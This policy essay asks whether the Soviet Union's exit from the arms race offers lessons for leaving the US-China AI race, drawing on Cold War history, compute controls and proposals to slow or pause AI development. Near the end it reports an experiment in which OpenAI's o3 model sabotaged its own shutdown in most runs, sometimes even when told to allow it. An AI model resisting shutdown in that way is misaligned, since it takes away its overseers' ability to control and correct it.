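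Russia's public reaction to Golden Dome closely resembles the Soviet reaction to SDI. On 20 August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that the programme included offensive weapons, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti's *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"* (2026). On 21 October a Foreign Ministry official, Konstantin Vorontsov, told the UN General Assembly that it would allow the United States to use force in and from space, in a speech that Russian state television carried in Vesti's *МИД*. Soviet officials had feared the same thing in 1985. China's Foreign Ministry said in May 2025 that Golden Dome had strong offensive implications and urged Washington to drop it.

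Neither Russia nor China has announced a space-based defence. Russia is relying on weapons that could get around a defence, with mixed success. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 km. Its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its tests have failed. In January 2026 China had more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. China began that expansion years before Golden Dome, so the American programme cannot have caused it. Golden Dome may, however, give Beijing a reason to continue.

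### The coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of officials flew to Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they cut off his telephones. The group included Oleg Baklanov, who had long managed the defence industry for the party, and General Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces.

The next morning an eight-man committee announced that it had taken power. Besides Baklanov, it included Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Alexander Tizyakov, a former arms factory director who now represented state industry. It also included the vice-president, the prime minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. Yazov sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance, and commanders hesitated to attack. Three young men died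 in a clash with armoured vehicles. Yazov withdrew the troops on 21 August.

Akhromeyev returned from holiday to help the committee and killed himself on 24 August. In a letter to Gorbachev, he said he had expected the attempt to fail but had believed since 1990 that the country was heading for ruin.

These men had reasons to resent the exit. Gorbachev had cut weapons production, and officers who came home from Eastern Europe often found no housing. But the plotters acted when they did because Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty on 20 August that would have given the Soviet republics much of the central government's power. In their appeal to the public, they complained mainly of disorder, shortages and the threatened break-up of the country. They also complained that Soviet citizens had lost respect abroad, yet they promised to honour existing international agreements. They did not renounce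 START, which Gorbachev had signed only 18 days before they confronted him.

### Did the cuts end a confrontation or a country?

In Paris in November 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a declaration that they were no longer adversaries, which is some of the best evidence that the cuts helped end the confrontation. On the same day they signed the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which Gorbachev had made possible by conceding that the stronger side should cut more. It also mattered that Eastern Europe's communist governments had by then fallen without Soviet intervention and that Germany had reunited. Western leaders might not have trusted the Soviet Union if it had cut its tanks in 1989 and then used the rest to put down those revolutions.

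Some evidence supports the harsher claim that the cuts helped to end the Soviet Union. If anger over the cuts helped to cause the failed coup, the cuts contributed indirectly to the collapse, because the coup destroyed what remained of central authority. Yeltsin then suspended the Communist Party in Russia, and Ukraine declared independence on 24 August. The withdrawals from Eastern Europe may also have led opposition movements to believe that Moscow would not use force, and the success of those movements encouraged nationalists in the Baltic republics.

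But the Soviet Union still had about 4.6 million soldiers after cutting 500,000. Troops killed demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989, in Baku in 1990 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and in August 1991 the tanks in Moscow were enough to storm the parliament. The coup committee lacked commanders willing to give the order, and another six tank divisions in East Germany would not have changed that. The contested elections of 1989 and 1990 gave leaders such as Yeltsin a popular mandate that the central government lacked, and the collapsing economy gave the republics a reason to keep their own revenue.

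China also made a large troop cut in the 1980s, without opening its political system, and its government survived. This suggests that political reform and economic failure were much more dangerous to the Soviet state than military cuts. But the two countries differed in other ways, especially in the Soviet republics' constitutional right to secede.

### Gorbachev as a warning

In December 2012, a few weeks after becoming China's party leader, Xi Jinping discussed the Soviet collapse on a tour of Guangdong province. The government did not publish his remarks, but the Chinese journalist Gao Yu released an account of them in early 2013. In it, Xi said the Soviet party fell largely because its members had lost their ideals and convictions. He complained that separating the army from the party had left the party disarmed, and that nobody was man enough to resist when Gorbachev gave the party up.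 The leaked account is probably right in substance, because Xi made much the same argument in a January 2013 speech that a party journal published in 2019.

Xi complained about who controlled the Soviet army, not its size. In September 2015 he announced a cut of 300,000 Chinese troops while tightening the party's hold over the rest. Many Chinese scholars of the Soviet collapse also blame leaders before Gorbachev for spending too much on heavy industry and the arms race. On this view, leaving the arms race was sensible, and Gorbachev's mistake was to loosen political control at the same time.

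A later leader could still conclude, more simply, that Gorbachev made a bad bargain. He gave up missiles and positions in Eastern Europe that Moscow could not easily recover, and received treaties that a future American president could lawfully leave. Four years after signing the INF Treaty, he lost office and the Soviet Union dissolved. Putin, who in 2005 called the Soviet collapse a great geopolitical catastrophe, has complained that the treaty made Moscow scrap its land-based missiles while the United States kept similar ones at sea. But Moscow also gained from the treaty, which removed the Pershings and kept new American missiles of that class out of Europe for the 31 years it lasted.

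## What does the case suggest about leaving an AI race?

Few of the conditions that let the Soviet Union leave the arms race hold fully for the AI race, the competition between companies and states to build the most capable AI first. China resembles the Soviet Union of 1985 more than the United States does, because it is behind in an expensive technology and may have cheaper ways to respond. But unlike missiles, AI earns money, and neither country has a fallback in AI as reliable as the Soviet nuclear arsenal was.

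### The race in late 2026

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among about five American companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks no government effectively regulates either.

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, partly because export controls keep the best chips and chip-making machines out of China. Ferguson quotes a May projection by the AI company Anthropic that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, though Anthropic was arguing for those controls.

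Some people in the AI industry want to slow down. Employees of leading AI companies have written an open letter on the subject (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and that companies must improve their models more slowly.

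In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside tests and let evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh reports in the newsletter essay *AI* (2026) that Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

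Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Unlike the Soviet exit, the plan would only slow a race that Anthropic still wants the United States to win.

The Trump administration has shown little interest in slowing down. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, answered Amodei's September appeal by saying that companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Axios reported that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic.

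### Is China racing?

Outsiders cannot be sure whether China's leaders are trying to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the United States does. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see no clear sign of such an effort in China's public statements or actions. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American companies and officials had constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. They worry that China will start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is doing so.

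Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take a much darker view in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think the Chinese Communist Party is investing in AI to bring about a world order that the United States cannot accept. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 fits either account, since a government can want the leading AI industry without trying to build superintelligence.

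The Soviet record is a reason to be careful about judging a government's plans from public evidence. In 1985 Moscow campaigned against SDI while secretly approving a programme to match it, so Beijing's silence about superintelligence proves little. Computing power is harder to hide, and the size of China's lag in it suggests that China could not easily win a race to superintelligence soon, whatever its leaders want.

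### Stargate and Star Wars

Sen and Pradhan (2025), in *Star Wars Syndrome*, compare SDI with Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other investors to spend $500 billion on American data centres, beginning with $100 billion. Trump announced the plan in January 2025. Sen and Pradhan see both as grand technical projects that provoke rivals and make co-operation harder. They also cite Elon Musk's doubt that the investors had the money.

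SDI and Stargate are most alike in their funding. Congress gave SDI much less than the Pentagon's estimate for its first stage, and Dodge and Hochberg report that spending on Stargate has lagged well behind what was announced. The projects are less alike in purpose. SDI was worth building only if it could stop Soviet missiles, so a good countermeasure removed the reason for it. Stargate's owners can rent out their data centres even if the United States never gains a strategic advantage from them. Sen and Pradhan also thought that China was about to overtake the United States, which has not happened.

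Other writers use different parts of nuclear history. Ferguson compares the present with the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet breaches of arms treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, many of them about the invention of the bomb, deterrence or international inspection. Its summary describes none about a state that left a race on its own.

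Hatz lists the usual objections to such comparisons, which are that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, that private firms build it, that software is hard to monitor, and that no event like Hiroshima has given governments a shared sense of alarm. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it shows which policies will not transfer.

### Which conditions of the Soviet exit hold?

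The conditions in the table and the judgements about them are inferences from the Soviet record. None of the writers on AI proposes the conditions as a test.

| Condition | Soviet Union, 1985–91 | United States | China | A single company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe fallback if the rival continues | Thousands of warheads | Safe from conquest, not from losing its lead | The same, with a smaller arsenal | None |
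| A cheaper way to offset the rival's lead | Decoys, anti-satellite weapons | Export controls, which leak | Copying American models | Copying rivals' models |
| Trusted advice that matching is unnecessary | Yes, but leaders took two years to act on it | Divided | Little public evidence | Divided |
| A felt cost | Severe by 1988 | Weak, because investors expect profits | A shortage of chips | High, but stopping may cost more |
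| A leader able to overrule those who gain from racing | Yes | Some power, little wish to use it | Yes | Yes, if investors and rivals allow it |
| A partner ready to talk | Yes, though slow to respond | Yes, on accidents and testing | Yes, on accidents and testing | Some rivals |
| Things inspectors can count | Missiles and launchers | Chips, not software | Chips, not software | Chips, not software |

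### What happens if the rival continues

Gorbachev could tell Reagan to go ahead with SDI because enough Soviet warheads would still get through. For a state leaving an AI race today, nuclear weapons offer the closest equivalent. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect missile defence. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver warheads, and no attacker could rehearse the whole operation. Soviet physicists had reasoned about SDI in much the same way.

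If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China has to win the AI race to be safe from invasion, though China's margin is thinner because its arsenal is much smaller. Rendall and colleagues also cite analysts who fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles. A government that shares this fear might act on it even if the analysts are wrong, as Karl Mueller also argues in the collection.

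Nuclear weapons are also little help against a rival that takes over foreign markets or breaks into a country's computers. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed an equivalent of assured retaliation for AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In Hatz's account, each state would hold back from seeking dominance because the others could attack its AI infrastructure. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would be as dependable as nuclear retaliation, because a cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

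A company that leaves an AI race has no fallback. Its competitors can take its customers and staff, and it may not have the money to start again.

### Are open-weight models an asymmetric response?

Soviet planners decided against copying SDI partly because an attacker could add decoys for less than a defender would spend to stop them. In AI, a follower can often copy a model for less than the leader spent inventing it. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Dodge and Hochberg report that DeepSeek trained its R1 model for less than $6 million, although Sen and Pradhan give almost the same figure for an earlier model, V3. The figure covers training but leaves out much of the research behind the model. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day.

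Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models, a method called distillation. They see a Chinese strategy of using American models to build free ones that damage the business of the companies that made the originals. (Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section in which they say this, working from their ideas.)

An invented example illustrates the damage. A company spends $10 billion on a new model and earns $1 billion a month from it, after running costs, until a free model matches it. The company makes $8 billion if that takes 18 months, but loses $4 billion if it takes six. Both cases are realistic, since Anthropic expected others to match Mythos, its model for finding flaws in software, in six to 18 months.

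In this sense open weights are an asymmetric response, because they threaten the revenue that pays for the American lead. But a Soviet decoy made a missile defence fail, while a free Chinese model leaves the American one working as well as before. The Chinese companies are also building the same kind of system as their rivals, so they are mostly still racing, only more cheaply. Distillation needs a leader to copy, so it works better for staying close behind than for getting ahead. The American company in the example might slow the race by cancelling its next model, or speed it up by releasing that model sooner.

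The United States has its own cheap measure, export controls, which could make it safer for American companies to slow down because China would catch up less quickly. Dodge and Hochberg want to tighten the controls for the opposite purpose, to win the race. They also show that the controls have serious gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

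### Who advises, who pays and who decides

Gorbachev's physicists told him that matching SDI was unnecessary because the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply. Few AI experts give governments comparable advice. Amodei warns in his essays that racing is dangerous, but a government can accept that and still think losing the race would be worse.

The experts also disagree about whether a fast race is more dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage answers that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners.

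Many of the best-informed advisers work for companies in the race, so officials can discount their advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the danger of commercial competition but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The Soviet scientists were easier to believe in this respect, since it was the ministries advocating a Soviet SDI that stood to gain from it.

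The AI race also takes up a smaller share of the economy than defence did in the Soviet Union. Ferguson expects Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. That is roughly 3 to 6 per cent a year of an American economy of about $30 trillion, compared with about 15 per cent for Soviet defence. Investors fund this willingly because they hope to earn the money back, but they may stop if the profits do not arrive. Ferguson doubts that the companies can earn the $2.7 trillion a year the higher figure would require. The race could therefore slow for financial reasons without any government deciding to leave it.

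The Soviet Union raced without private arms companies, but profit may still matter where it exists. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced its waiting period. A morning's trading is poor evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the 14-day wait to cost much. Rivals can therefore learn little from the wait about how much Anthropic would sacrifice.

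Some Americans also feel burdened by the AI race. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent wanted regulation of AI, and an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Trump's voters share the concern. But Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes AI rules, has raised more than $125 million. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order to set up voluntary government reviews of new models, reportedly because Sacks objected, and he signed a weaker one in June. Trump could have overruled the industry's allies but, unlike Gorbachev, he largely agreed with them.

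Xi Jinping could overrule Chinese companies more easily. He regards Gorbachev as a warning, but mainly against loosening the party's control, so Gorbachev's example need not stop a Chinese leader from restraining AI. China's head of state security has called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies. The party fears losing control of its army and might also fear losing control of AI, although there is no public sign that this has led Beijing to hold back its companies.

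### Who is willing to talk

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same agreement in *Urgent* (2026). Ahead of the next Trump–Xi meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

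None of this commits either government to slow down. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert. The talks look more like the experts' meetings on nuclear testing in 1986 and 1987, which led to joint measurements of explosions rather than the halt Gorbachev wanted. Even so, governments that agree on how to test a model would find it easier to agree on limits later.

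Companies also have partners. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce common standards, such as hardware or watermarks that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. Firms would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets.

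### What inspectors could count

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, with nothing for an inspector to see. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because any check thorough enough to work would expose military and commercial secrets.

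Chips are easier to count. Hatz cites Baker, who argues that verification might be no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips. The count would not have to be perfect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a banned model needs 100,000 chips running for 100 days. A government that hid 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days to train it, and inspectors would have nearly three years to find them.

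Chip limits become less effective as better methods reduce the computing required. If that requirement fell by two-thirds each year, after two years the hidden chips could do the job in 111 days. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip limits could therefore gain time, but they would not stay effective as long as a ban on a class of missile. Inspectors also cannot recover a model's weights once somebody has released or stolen them.

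### A lead that may compound

Moscow could safely cut its missiles first, as Sakharov proposed, because it would have seen an American defence coming years ahead. Competitors in an AI race might not get such warning, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader starts work six months before its rival. If each generation of models takes 12 months to build, the leader is never more than one generation ahead. If instead each generation halves the time needed for the next, the first four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the leader finishes its fourth after 22.5 months. By then the rival, which finished its first after 18 months, is still working on its second, so the leader is three generations ahead.

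This is the strongest reason to fear leaving an AI race, and also the least certain. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues answer that new ideas still take time to pass through factories, purchasing and everyday use. Secrets also leak. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would probably stay close behind even a very well-guarded AI programme.

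Amodei's waiting period is aimed at this feedback. It would set a minimum time between completing a model and using it to build the next, but companies could still improve their models.

### A danger to the winner

Rendall and colleagues stress a risk that has no close parallel in the missile race. A company or state could build a superintelligence whose goals differ from what its makers intended and then be unable to stop it, which would harm the winner of the race along with everyone else.

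How much the risk of losing control of AI should deter a government from racing depends on how likely that outcome is. Suppose the government values winning at 100 and losing control at −1,000. If a rushed programme has a 5 per cent chance of losing control, winning the race is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. The value falls to zero at about 9 per cent. At 20 per cent it is −120, and the government should not want to win that way. Nobody can measure the real probability, and officials who think defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction would accept a much higher risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect some officials to reason like this, as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

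A shared danger makes mutual restraint more attractive, so each side needs less trust in the other before trying it. But it also makes it less useful for one side to leave the race alone. When Gorbachev gave up the SS-20s, he reduced the danger of war even if Washington changed nothing else, because the treaty also removed the Pershings. If the United States stopped building advanced AI and a Chinese company then lost control of a system, Americans would still be in danger.

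For that reason, Rendall and colleagues want states to share AI safety methods even while they compete. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Ding, whom Hatz cites, found that sharing more complex safety technology needed much more trust, because it risked exposing secrets about the weapons. Sharing AI safety methods may have the same problem, because some require access to the model.

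### Détente, denial or a pause

Ferguson wants a détente between the United States and China. American companies would agree not to release ever more powerful models to the public, and the two governments would keep others from getting models as capable as Mythos, much as the nuclear powers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Ferguson thinks China should negotiate now because it is behind and might otherwise fear an American cyberattack enough to seize control of Taiwan's chip industry.

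Dodge and Hochberg agree that China wants arms control because it is behind, but they expect it to sign and cheat while American courts make American companies comply. They would deny China chips and develop AI as fast as possible. Their account of history is selective. The INF Treaty eliminated every missile it covered, under inspection, and Russia's breach, which ended the treaty, came after inspections had stopped. Their own evidence is also hard to reconcile with their advice to go fast. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

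Gorbachev's example only partly supports Ferguson. Gorbachev negotiated because he feared losing the next stage of the race, but the Soviet Union already had as many nuclear weapons as the United States. China has not caught up with the United States in AI, and it might see a freeze as an attempt to lock in the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, say Stalin's government rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan that way.

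*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) makes the proposal most like a Soviet unilateral step. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. He proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

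American officials dismissed Gorbachev's first nuclear test moratorium as easy to reverse, and a pause in AI development could meet the same response. A pause by the United States, as the leader in AI, would be more convincing because the country would be giving up part of an advantage it could not be sure of recovering. But Chinese officials could not tell whether American laboratories had really stopped unless Washington let them check that the chips were idle.
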